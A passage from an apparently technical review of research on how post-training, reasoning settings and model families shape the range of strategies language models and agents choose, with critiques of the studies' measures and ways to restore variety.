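With its reasoning off, the finished Think model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that were almost as varied as the base model's, but much worse than those it wrote with reasoning on. A language model acting as judge preferred the summaries written with reasoning off to a human reference summary only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those written with it on. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from summaries that are poor in different ways.

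For the remaining tasks, the two studies' results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Karouzos and colleagues asked whether a trained model regains the base model's variety when it stops reasoning. Sha and colleagues, who never tested a base model, asked whether one model's range is narrower with reasoning than without it.

Suppose an agent takes the hall in 95 per cent of runs even when it answers immediately. Switching off its reasoning will not restore variety, because its immediate choices are already narrow. Another agent might divide its immediate choices between the hall, the kitchen and the garden. Reasoning would narrow that agent's range if it always listed the routes in the same order and took the first one that worked. The three exceptions in the board games resemble the first agent, and most of the other 21 comparisons resemble the second.

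The studies also measured different things. In tic-tac-toe, the researchers could count exactly which actions the model chose. The Olmo 3 figures measure how similar the final answers are, and Karouzos and colleagues note that they did not measure how varied the reasoning was. Two mathematics solutions that reach the same result by different methods could look very similar once the reasoning is removed. The Think models also had not learned to answer without reasoning, whereas Qwen3-8B has settings for answering with and without it.

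Sha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model begins with slight preferences among equally good moves and that reasoning reinforces them until one move dominates. In Foster's matching-pennies experiment, models often worked out that they should mix their actions and then settled on one anyway, which suggests another possible explanation. Reading the models' reasoning could help to distinguish these explanations. A model that correctly lists three equal moves and always takes the first has a fixed way of breaking ties, while one that wrongly argues that its favourite is better has misjudged the position.

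Either way, researchers need to measure an agent's range with the reasoning setting that it will use in practice.

### Reinforcement learning in mazes

RLVR slightly raised the variety of the Olmo 3 Think model's text, but it narrowed models' choices in a maze experiment reported in *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and the smaller SmolLM3-3B-Base, using SFT on 30,000 solved mazes and then RLVR on 12,000 mazes. Each move was left, right, up or down, so the same action could not be counted as different because of its wording.

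The researchers ran each version 1,000 times through each of 50 mazes and calculated the entropy of the cells it visited. Entropy fell after RLVR, from 2.34 to 1.81 for Qwen3 and from 1.93 to 1.61 for SmolLM3. They do not report entropy for the base models, so the experiment does not show how much range SFT had already removed.

Visit entropy is an imperfect measure of how much a model's strategy varies, because it also depends on how many cells the model visits. A model that followed the same ten-cell route in every run would have a visit entropy of ln 10 = 2.30, compared with 1.79 for a six-cell route. Shorter routes or fewer wrong turns could therefore account for some of the fall in entropy.

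A second test looked at what happened when software blocked certain moves. These are the success rates of the two Qwen3 versions on 500 mazes:

| | After SFT | After SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No moves blocked | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Next step of the shortest route blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

RLVR made the model better at solving mazes unaided. But the SFT version did far better than the RLVR version when the software kept both from hitting walls. Saha and colleagues conclude that RLVR taught the model to avoid illegal moves but made it try fewer legal ones. This is plausible because a model that wanders widely has a good chance of finding the exit of a small maze if it can't make illegal moves. However, success rates are only indirect evidence of how many routes a model tries.

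The last row of the table shows that blocking the shortest route cut the success rate by half for the SFT version and by about 65 per cent for the RLVR version, but there were so few successes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The narrower models produced by RLVR were also better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers placed each version at 2,500 dead ends, where the only useful move was to turn back. RLVR raised the average probability of turning back from 0.7 to 15.4 per cent for Qwen3 and from 6.5 to 16.9 per cent for SmolLM3. An agent can therefore make more similar choices across runs while being better at changing course within a run.

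The same study found narrowing in mathematics. The researchers gave models 200 partly written solutions, sampled 128 continuations of each, and had a language model group them by mathematical meaning. Compared with SFT alone, RLVR reduced the number of groups by an average of 2.3 for Qwen3 and 8.0 for Gemma 3 12B, and reduced entropy by 0.17 and 0.43, respectively. This comparison is better controlled than the one based on cells visited in a maze, because both versions continued the same text. But the groups could include continuations that lead to wrong answers, so some of the loss may be harmless.

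The previous section showed that reinforcement learning can make a model choose its early favourite even more often if nothing penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Neither the training here nor the Olmo 3 Think line used such a penalty, so it cannot explain why RLVR had opposite effects in the two. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had so little variety left after SFT and DPO that RLVR could hardly reduce it further. That would also explain why RLVR did reduce variety in the Instruct line on GSM8K, where more remained.

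### Strategic phrases that become more varied

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that strategies become *more* varied during reinforcement learning. The researchers tracked phrases that direct reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they collected three-to-five-word sequences from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20 per cent of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

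They then calculated the entropy of how often each phrase appeared. This entropy rose steadily during training in the Qwen models, and in a Llama model it began to rise after an initial phase. Next-word entropy fell over the same period, while accuracy and solution length increased. The trends looked the same when they removed a random 30 per cent of the phrases.

This supports the earlier point that next-word entropy is not strategy entropy, but it is much weaker evidence that the range of strategies grew. "Let's try a different approach" marks a change of approach but does not identify the new one. A model could use a varied mix of such phrases in every solution and still solve the problem by the same method each time, so its phrase entropy would be high even though its strategy entropy across repeated attempts was zero.

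The longer solutions also complicate the comparison because they contain more phrases, and entropy estimates tend to rise with sample size. Comparing equal numbers of phrases from each checkpoint would remove that effect.

A direct test would count the different methods each checkpoint uses when it solves the same problem many times. The mathematics test by Saha and colleagues comes closer to this because it groups continuations from a shared starting point by what they do, and it found a decrease in variety. Both results could be true if models learn to check and redirect their work more often while choosing from fewer methods.

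### What carries over from text to actions

The SFT result generalizes best. Training on narrow examples reduced the variety of Olmo 3's answers, and it also reduced the variety of moves in the board-game experiments, which were much better controlled. Similarly, one-sided examples gave the models a one-sided default in Dierking and colleagues' experiment with everyday dilemmas.

A model that uses few strategies by default may still be able to carry out others. In Zhou and Li's number puzzles, a trained model often completed a neglected strategy when the researchers wrote the first step for it. Anyone who compares checkpoints should therefore measure both the range of strategies each one chooses unprompted and how well it carries out the others when told to. If only the range shrinks, a different prompt may restore it. A drop in both measures suggests that training has damaged the skill itself.

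The size of a loss of diversity in text does not show how many strategies a model has lost, so a 62 per cent fall in embedding distance does not mean that it has lost 62 per cent of its strategies. If SFT taught an agent to write every plan in the same format, the embedding distance between its plans would fall even if it still divided its deliveries evenly between the hall, the kitchen and the garden.

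The evidence from Olmo 3 on DPO concerns only text. As the previous section explained, raters who reward a style of writing could make an agent's plans read alike without changing what it does, but a consistent preference for cautious plans could narrow its actions considerably.

Researchers could test this by running the same Olmo 3 checkpoints as agents on tasks with several known solutions. The base model would be the hardest to include, because it has not learned to follow instructions or request tools in the right format, and many of its runs would fail as a result. Worked examples in the prompt would help with the format but might also suggest a strategy. The checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR can all follow instructions, so comparing them would be easier and would show how preference tuning affects an agent's choices.

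## Comparing model families and checking whether they choose alike

Models from different developers differ in size, data and training at once, so comparing them rarely shows what caused a difference, but it can show whether each family has its own habits and whether families favour the same strategies. Families differ on average, for example in how often their agents state a plan. Yet when researchers asked models and people to name any city or colour, models from different developers gave the same answer far more often than people did.

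### Habits across 80 models

The 27,803 runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled are a sample from 345,667 runs published with 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with at most 30 runs for any combination of model, agent software and type of task. For the correction for tasks and software mentioned earlier, the researchers treated each measurement as a sum:

value = overall average + task effect + software effect + model effect + remainder.

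The researchers estimated all these effects together, including the model's. If people ran one program almost only with Claude models, and Claude models planned more than most, a calculation that ignored the model would attribute the extra planning to the program and subtract it from Claude's score. The researchers also dropped any program that had run only one model, because they could not separate the program's effect from the model's.

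The sum assumes that a program shifts every model by the same amount. But a program that requires a written plan may change a terse model a lot and barely change one that always plans, so a single correction would suit neither.

The researchers began with 318 measurements, 211 of what agents did and 107 of the words they used. They kept those that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different enough between models. The 79 that survived fell into six groups, which the paper calls traits:

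- planful: the agent states what it will do next at almost every step;
- deliberate: it analyses each new result before acting;
- talkative: it writes full sentences instead of terse notes;
- responsible: it uses words such as "we", "you" and "please";
- energetic: it narrates its own checking in the first person, with cheerful interjections;
- absolutist: it uses many negations and words such as "always" and "never".

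Only the first two traits concern actions, and the trait names are broader than what was measured. A "responsible" model writes politely but may not behave responsibly. The researchers found nearly the same two action traits when they left out each of the 12 task types in turn.

#### How much the family explains

The paper gives a score for each model, where 0 is the average model and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Grouping the planful scores by developer gives this picture for the largest families:

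| Developer | Models | Average planful score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 | −1.04 | −2.65 and 0.86 |
| Google | 6 | −0.49 | −1.20 and 0.06 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | −0.07 | −1.19 and 1.29 |
| Anthropic | 14 | 0.21 | −0.96 and 1.98 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 5 | 0.79 | 0.22 and 1.11 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.05 and 1.57 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 and 1.72 |

Across all the listed models, the developer accounts for about half of the variation in planful scores and 29 per cent of the variation in deliberate scores. Grouping the models at random into the same number of families would account for about 13 per cent. So models from the same family tend to score alike, at least in planning, but they can still differ a lot. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 and the October version −0.96, a wider gap than that between the OpenAI and Anthropic averages.

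A family's average is also a poor guide to any single run. After the corrections, differences between models accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in the share of a run spent on planning. The other 76 per cent came from differences between runs of the same model, partly because those runs involved different problems.

The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that the corrections did not remove all the effects of circumstances. It has two entries, one with a release date in its name and one without, that appear to be the same model. Their planful scores are −0.03 and −0.69, and their absolutist scores are −0.66 and 2.38. If one model's absolutist score can differ by three standard deviations between two sets of records, small differences on that trait are not evidence that model families differ.

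OpenAI's low scores may partly reflect missing text, since some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which leaves fewer stated plans to label. But OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can record, also scored low (−1.28 and −1.71).

#### Newer models plan more

Newer models tended to have higher planful scores. The correlation was 0.42, so release date accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. Planful models also tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). Newer models are better in many other ways that could explain this, so the correlation does not establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that planning directly aids success.

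The trend has brought most families closer together. The highest-numbered models listed from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax have planful scores between 0.86 and 1.72, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores −0.49. These families have converged in how they work, but not necessarily in the strategies they choose, because two agents can both announce a plan at every step and still announce different plans.

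It also leaves open whether newer models choose from a narrower range, because the labels measure variety within a run, not between runs.

### Strategy entropy in four laboratories' models

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports a figure for the range of strategies chosen by one model from each of four Chinese laboratories in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points a round, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

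Each model wrote complete strategies in words instead of playing round by round. For each style of prompt, it wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. A single outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned all of them into programs. In earlier studies of this kind, each model had translated its own strategies, so poor coding could make a model's strategies look unusual.

To measure range, Zúñiga Bolívar calculated how often each strategy cooperated, sorted these rates into ten equal bins, and took the entropy of the bins. The figures below are averages over the three attitudes, in nats:

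| | Direct prompt | Model revises its own strategy | Game disguised as a real-world situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.22 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.73 |

An entropy of 1.69 nats corresponds to 5.4 equally common bins out of ten, and an entropy of zero corresponds to one bin. No model consistently has the widest or narrowest range. DeepSeek has the highest entropy with the direct prompt, GLM when the models revise their strategies, and Kimi when the prompt disguises the game. For three of the four models, changing the prompt moved the entropy about as much as switching to another laboratory's model did, so a ranking of the laboratories based on a single prompt would partly reflect the choice of prompt.

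Entropy over cooperation rates is also only a rough measure of strategy entropy, because different strategies can produce the same rate. One strategy might copy the opponent's last move, while another might cooperate until the opponent first defects and never again. Against an opponent that always cooperates, both cooperate in every round and fall into the same bin. Qwen's zero entropy therefore shows identical cooperation rates within each attitude, but it doesn't establish that the 25 strategies are the same.

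The paper's main claim is based on simulations that each began with 12 agents, four of each attitude. Successful agents multiplied until one attitude remained. With the direct prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 9 per cent of simulations for DeepSeek, 8 for GLM, 2 for Kimi and 1 for Qwen. Four of the six differences between pairs of models were statistically significant, and Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory that develops a model determines how cooperative it is.

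The evidence is weaker than the tests suggest. Each percentage comes from 500 simulations that reuse the same 75 strategies, so the margin of error includes random variation between simulations but not variation in which strategies the model happened to write. The order also changes with the prompt. DeepSeek went from the highest to the lowest in the disguised version, where the figures were 13 per cent for DeepSeek, 14 for Qwen, 18 for Kimi and 21 for GLM. With only one model per laboratory, we also can't tell whether a result is typical of the laboratory's models or peculiar to the one tested. Models from the same developer can differ greatly, as the three Granite models did when they played Chicken in opposite ways.

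The study's results support its title. Its four Chinese models and four Western models from earlier work both averaged 5 per cent aggressive takeovers, and the differences within each group were larger than the difference between the groups. The comparison is loose because the two sets of results used different translators, but whether a model is Chinese seems to be a poor predictor of how an agent will play.

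### Matching when nobody has to match

To find out whether models choose alike, researchers need a situation with many equally good options and a comparison with people. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, provide both. They put 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet, to 16 models and 301 people in the United States. There were three versions of the task:

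- picking: give any valid answer;
- coordination: give the same answer as another player, who receives the same instructions;
- divergence: give a different answer from the other player.

Each model answered each version of each question 50 times, always in a new conversation. Each person saw one version and could win a dollar. The models' prompt included a sentence about a reward, but they received no money.

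The measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two independent answers match. For a single model, this is the share of matching pairs of runs, the same quantity used earlier to measure range. For two models with answer distributions p and q, it is Σ pq.

| Agreement rate | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 53% |
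| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The last column is the one to compare with the human results. Each person answered a question once, so the 14 per cent measures agreement between individuals, and the matching figure for models is 37 per cent. The 58 per cent measures how often one model repeats itself. It has no human equivalent, because nobody asked the same person for a city 50 times with no memory of having answered.

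When rewarded for agreeing, models coordinated better than people, and they didn't just repeat their usual answers. The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of the models' number choices in the picking version and 78.8 per cent in the coordination version. The models switched to an answer that another player would probably think of too, as people do when they choose heads in a game of matching coins.

When the task rewarded different answers, models did worse than people. Two players who each choose a letter at random will match about 4 per cent of the time. The models usually wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but separate copies often arrived at the same one. The models could readily list many valid answers when the researchers asked, so lack of knowledge does not explain this.

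Individual models varied widely around the averages. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92 per cent of the time in the picking version, 92 per cent in coordination and 93 per cent in divergence, so the instructions made almost no difference to how often it did so. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself 65 per cent of the time in picking, 75 per cent in coordination and 11 per cent in divergence. On average, models that write out their reasoning were better at diverging.

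The models' prompts for coordination and divergence include the instruction "Think thoroughly before you answer", but the picking prompt does not, although the researchers say that the three versions differ only in their incentives. Some of the change from picking to the other two versions may therefore come from extra reasoning. This does not affect the contrast between coordination and divergence, because both prompts contain the instruction.

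#### Agreement mixes narrowness with sameness

Two models agree often only when they have similar favourites and narrow distributions. Models A and D from the parcel errand have almost identical distributions, but both spread their runs over three routes, so they agree only 35 per cent of the time. Two copies of the narrow model B agree 90 per cent of the time, while B and C, which are equally narrow but have different favourites, agree 6 per cent of the time.

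The two columns for models help to separate these. In the picking version, different models would agree 58 per cent of the time, as often as copies do, if they all had the same distribution, and never if they had no answers in common. They actually agree 37 per cent of the time, which is closer to the first case. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would measure the overlap more directly, but calculating it requires each model's full distribution.

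Pairs of models that agreed more often in the picking version also tended to agree more often in the divergence version, where agreement is a problem. A simple test with no stakes can therefore help an experimenter judge whether two agents will get in each other's way.

Naming a flower is a single choice, far simpler than the series of actions an agent takes to complete a task. But the experiment shows how models choose when no option is better than the others, and agents often face such choices in their work.

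### Research ideas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied a more realistic task. They ran five language models in five kinds of research software and collected 219,655 proposals for scientific studies in 155 research areas. Each proposal started from five related papers. Most of the software could also search for more papers, and all of it prompted the model to be original. The study still measured only text, since nobody carried out the proposals.

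Their measure, exploration breadth, is the mean embedding distance between proposals in the same area. It was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers in those areas. The gap of 0.045 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.042 to 0.049, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared in 11 of 12 fields, all but mathematics.

The breadth scale has no natural unit, so a difference of 7.5 per cent can mean very different things. Suppose that two proposals in the same direction of research are typically 0.30 apart and two in different directions 0.65 apart. A breadth of 0.599 then means that two human papers share a direction 15 per cent of the time, and a breadth of 0.554 means that two agent proposals share one 27 per cent of the time. The effective number of directions falls by nearly half, from 6.9 to 3.6. Suppose instead that the agents' common format brings every pair of texts 7.5 per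 cent closer. Breadth then falls by the same amount without the loss of any direction.

Sorting a sample of proposals and papers by research direction, with people checking the categories, would show which reading is more accurate. The task could also be a cause, because a proposal that combines five papers will probably lie closer to the middle of an area than any one of the five. A human who had to work in the same way might also score below 0.599.

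Proposals from the same model had an average breadth of about 0.550, compared with 0.570 for proposals from different models. The two figures would be equal if all five models' ideas came from one common pool, so replacing one model with another adds some variety, though the total is still below that of the human papers. In the first of the two invented readings, two proposals would share a direction 29 per cent of the time within a model and 23 per cent across models. Changing the software had about the same effect as changing the model (0.572). These averages are approximate because GPT-5.4 has a different human baseline from the other four models (0.585), which suggests that it covered a different selection of papers.

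The proposals were also alike in that most introduced a new method but kept a research question from the five starting papers. A new method appeared in 90.4 per cent of them, while only 10.5 per cent had a research question that was absent from those papers.

### Coding tools

Counts of the tools that coding agents pick come closer to measuring strategy, because picking a tool commits the agent to a way of building the software. The company Amplifying published such counts in 2026. In some categories one agent chose the same tool in over 90 per cent of runs, while agents from different developers agreed in 7 of 12 categories. This is the company's own study and has not been repeated, so its results call for caution.

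Taken at face value, the figures show strong narrowing but only moderate agreement between agents. Agreement in 7 out of 12 categories is less surprising if each category has few credible tools. With three equally attractive tools per category and no shared preference, two agents would agree in four categories on average, and in seven or more about 7 per cent of the time. With two tools per category, they would agree in six on average, so seven would be unremarkable.

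### Open-ended text

*Artificial Hivemind* also compares different models' answers to the same request. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose developers are in different countries, reached 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and found that these pairs typically have similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range in *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore about what two different ideas would produce. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that level two to three times as often, so some of their similarity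 remains unexplained.

The researchers' count of metaphors gives clearer evidence of sameness than the embeddings do. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 answers, so at least ten of the 15 models must have used a river in more than half of their answers. Models from all three developers share this favourite, though the answers also include dozens of other comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other topics would probably show less agreement.

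Neither study included metaphors from people for comparison. English speakers have compared time to a river for centuries, so it is unclear how much of the 80 per cent is peculiar to models.

### Why different models might make the same choice

#### The common choice is better

When one strategy is best, every competent agent should choose it, and agreement is desirable. This may explain much of the agreement among coding agents, since a popular tool often has better documentation and more people who can maintain the result. It cannot explain the agreement in the picking experiment, where every valid answer was equally good.

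Models also agree on wrong answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain all of their agreement. Ballestero and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models' wrong answers are highly correlated. But people would also agree on a question with one tempting wrong answer, so this evidence needs a human comparison too.

Models from different families may choose the same strategy because it works best. An experimenter can test this by telling agents to use each strategy in turn. If the common choice does no better than the others, something else produced the agreement.

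#### Shared data

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If that text mentions Paris more often than Porto, base models from every developer will tend to choose Paris. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that models may also choose alike because text written by one model ends up in another's training data. The paper tests neither explanation, because most developers keep their data secret.

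Some developers openly train their models on answers from other developers' models. The Olmo 3 Think models, for example, learned from the answers of two other developers' models. If imitation spreads strategies, a student model should choose the same strategies as its teacher more often than it chooses the same ones as an equally capable model that wasn't used to train it. Researchers could already test this with Olmo 3.

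#### Shared training methods

Most developers also use the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. This can make models agree more often without making their preferences more similar. Suppose that two base models each take the hall 60 per cent of the time and the garden 40 per cent, because they were trained on the same text. They agree in 52 per cent of runs. If preference tuning then sharpens both to 94 and 6, as a preference for typical text could do, they agree in 89 per cent. The two models' distributions are identical both before and after tuning, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them stays at zero.

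The same narrowing would make models less alike if they started with different preferences. A model that chooses the hall 60 per cent of the time and one that chooses the garden 60 per cent of the time agree in 48 per cent of runs before the sharpening and 11 per cent after it. This may be why models can narrow strongly yet be only moderately alike, as in the counts of coding tools. Raters with similar tastes would make models more alike by moving them all towards the same options, wherever they began.

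These explanations predict that the similarity between models will appear at different stages of training. If data alone is responsible, base models from different developers should already make the same choices about as often as the finished models do. If later training amplifies a shared tendency, the base models should have the same most common choice but match much less often than the finished models. If raters' preferences are responsible, the most common choice should differ between base models but be the same across finished models. None of the studies in this section compared base models with finished ones, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

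#### A comparison that could tell them apart

A useful experiment would include several models from each family, because one model cannot represent a developer. With four models from each of four families, there are 24 pairs within families and 96 pairs across them. If each family has its own tendencies, pairs within families should agree more often than pairs across them, and the gap should be larger than when the experimenter shuffles the family labels at random. If both kinds of pair agree often, models from different developers also choose alike.

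This experiment could reuse the tasks and controls from the experiment on size proposed earlier. The researchers would add a second wording of each prompt, because the prompt changed the results so much in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and would have people attempt the tasks too. The models would work separately, since agents that talk to each other can influence one another's choices. The researchers would report how often each model's choices match those of its own copies alongside how often they match those of the other models. Readers could then see how much of the matching comes from each model using few strategies and how much comes from different models favouring the same one.

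## Widening the range of strategies again

Developers can widen a model's range of strategies without retraining it, by changing how they sample from it or what they ask for. Retraining takes more compute but can widen the range further. Most of these methods have been shown to work only on text. The main exception is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for acting differently from its other attempts at the same task.

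### Changing the sampling settings

Raising the temperature is easy, but it flattens the probabilities at every token, not just the one that decides the strategy. Suppose a single token decides the route, with model B's probabilities of 95, 3 and 2 per cent. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so at T = 1.5 the hall's probability falls only to 85 per cent. Suppose also that the plan has 200 other tokens, and that at each of them 1,000 nonsensical options share a probability of 0.01 per cent. At T = 1, about 98 per cent of plans contain no nonsense. At T = 1.5, the nonsensical options' combined probability rises to 2.1 per cent per token, and only about 1 per cent of plans contain no nonsense. A lower top-p would remove most of the nonsense, but it can also remove rare strategies.

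*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off in stories sampled at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. Higher temperatures lowered the judged quality of stories from ordinary SFT models and, beyond a certain point, added no variety.

Fu and colleagues, who ran the spray-bottle task in ALFWorld, also tested their ordinary agent with two settings that lower the scores of tokens already in the text. The average distance between successful runs, based on the locations they visited, barely changed, going from 0.086 to 0.090 with one setting and 0.087 with the other. Both settings discourage repetition within a piece of text, but each run starts with no record of the others, so the settings don't discourage the agent from taking the same route again.

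### Asking for several plans at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, also suggested a remedy called verbalised sampling. The user prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. This requires a model that can describe a spread of answers, as Jang and colleagues' tuned models could. Software should make the draw rather than the model, because Foster's models rarely followed stated probabilities without a random-number tool.

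Springer and colleagues tested a related prompt that asks for several different stories in one reply, but not for their probabilities. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model labeled features such as each story's location and genre, and the researchers measured variety as the entropy of these labels. Asking for several stories increased variety, but no prompt they tested restored it to the level of the base models.

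In the same experiment, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The exception was Llama, whose stories were about equally varied at every size when the prompt asked for several. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger tuned models write less varied stories because they fit the post-training examples more closely. In their own training runs, the models that fit those examples best did write the least varied stories. The released models are weaker evidence because their developers may not have tuned every size the same way.

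### Reasoning in another language

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) changed the language in which models reason. They began the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into the chosen language, which led the model to continue in that language. They then inserted an English sentence so that the final answer was in English. They collected 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at a temperature of 0.6 and used a trained classifier to group equivalent answers. The table shows the number of groups as a percentage of the number of answers.

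| | English reasoning | Average of 14 other languages | One answer from each of the 15 languages | Quality out of 100, English and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 43.7% | 96.8 and 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 96.9 and 95.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 46.5% | 97.4 and 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 95.8 and 93.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, mixing the languages used for reasoning raised the number of different answers from about 4.3 to 6.6 out of 15. English reasoning needed a temperature of 2.0 to match the variety that mixed languages gave at 1.0. The gains were smaller on a second set of questions, where reasoning in other languages raised Qwen3-32B's figure only from 27.0 to 27.5 per cent on average.

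Since the model's parameters stay the same, it must be capable of a wider range of answers than it shows when it reasons in English. But some of the added variety may come from weaker reasoning. The DeepSeek model's quality fell from 95.8 to 89.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew, one of the languages that added the most variety. Xu and Zhang also tested only answers, so an agent that reasons in Hebrew might still take the hall every time.

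### A procedure for one planning decision

These results suggest a way to widen an agent's choices without retraining it. Suppose an agent almost always delivers the parcel through the hall, though its owner would accept any route that works.

1. In a new conversation, ask the model for five different ways to do the errand, with the probability that it would choose each. Suppose it gives "through the hall" 50 per cent, "down the corridor" 14, the kitchen 12, the cellar 20 and the garden 4.
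2. Merge descriptions of the same strategy. The corridor is the hall, so the hall has 64 per cent.
3. Remove strategies that would fail or break a rule. Without the cellar, which has no way through, the rest rescale to 80 per cent for the hall, 15 for the kitchen and 5 for the garden.
4. Choose the weights. These give an effective number of 1.8 strategies, compared with 1.3 for model B. If the routes are equally good, equal weights raise it to 3.
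5. Have a program draw a random number between 0 and 1. With the weights from step 3, a number below 0.80 means the hall, one from 0.80 to 0.95 the kitchen, and a higher one the garden. A draw of 0.87 selects the kitchen.
6. Tell the agent to go through the kitchen, and check its recorded actions, because agents often depart from their plans.
7. If the kitchen door is locked, remove the kitchen and draw again from the other routes.

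If the list omits a strategy that works, repeating step 1 with reasoning in another language may produce it. The procedure requires at least one extra request, and when it selects a worse strategy, the agent is slower or less reliable. It is therefore best suited to decisions where the strategies are about equally good or where many copies of the agent could fail together.

### Adding more agents

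Adding copies of a model does not change how likely each copy is to choose a given route. Ten independent copies of model B would use only 1.45 different routes on average, and 100 copies would use 2.8. If three copies were each assigned a different route, they would use all three.

If the copies have to agree, a larger group can even have a narrower range. Suppose each copy has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the hall and a 40 per cent chance of preferring the garden, and the group decides by majority vote. A group of three chooses the hall 65 per cent of the time, a group of seven 71 per cent, and a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

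Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of agents that discussed a topic and then wrote one research proposal. For each condition, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, and calculated the proposals' Vendi score.

Variety increased slightly with group size, from a score of about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and treat the fall in this ratio, from 1.03 to 0.47, as a loss of efficiency. But each discussion produces one proposal however many agents take part, so there is little reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the group. If the score had stayed at 3.1, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44.

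The roles in the prompts made a larger difference. Groups of early-career researchers scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A language model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to expertise combined with hierarchy, but the evidence for this is mixed. Proposals from groups with no roles were about as tightly clustered as those from groups with a senior leader, and groups with a hierarchy of senior and junior researchers still produced fairly varied proposals. When all the agents took part as equals, those in senior roles produced more varied proposals than those in junior roles.

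Agents that wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's started with the most variety, which fits the paper's argument that interaction narrows the range. The model also matters, since GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in the same narrow area under every role and structure the researchers tried. The researchers also argue that more capable models write better but more similar proposals, although the models they compared differ in training as well as capability.

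### Fine-tuning towards a matched range

The cheapest way to retrain a model to use a wider range of strategies is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples that vary as much as its outputs should. Sha and colleagues did this by training on all the best moves in tic-tac-toe. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used people's answers as the target and found that some models' answers were too varied before fine-tuning.

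Their measure compares the probability that two of a model's answers match with the probability that two people's answers match:

collision ratio = (model's matching probability) / (people's matching probability).

A ratio above 1 means the model's range is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too wide, which the researchers call over-dispersion. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people choose each of three answers, two people picked at random give the same answer 38 per cent of the time. If a model chooses those answers 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time, two of its answers match 66.5 per cent of the time, and the ratio is 66.5 / 38, or 1.75. If it chooses all three equally often, two of its answers match 33.3 per cent of the time, and the ratio is 0.88.

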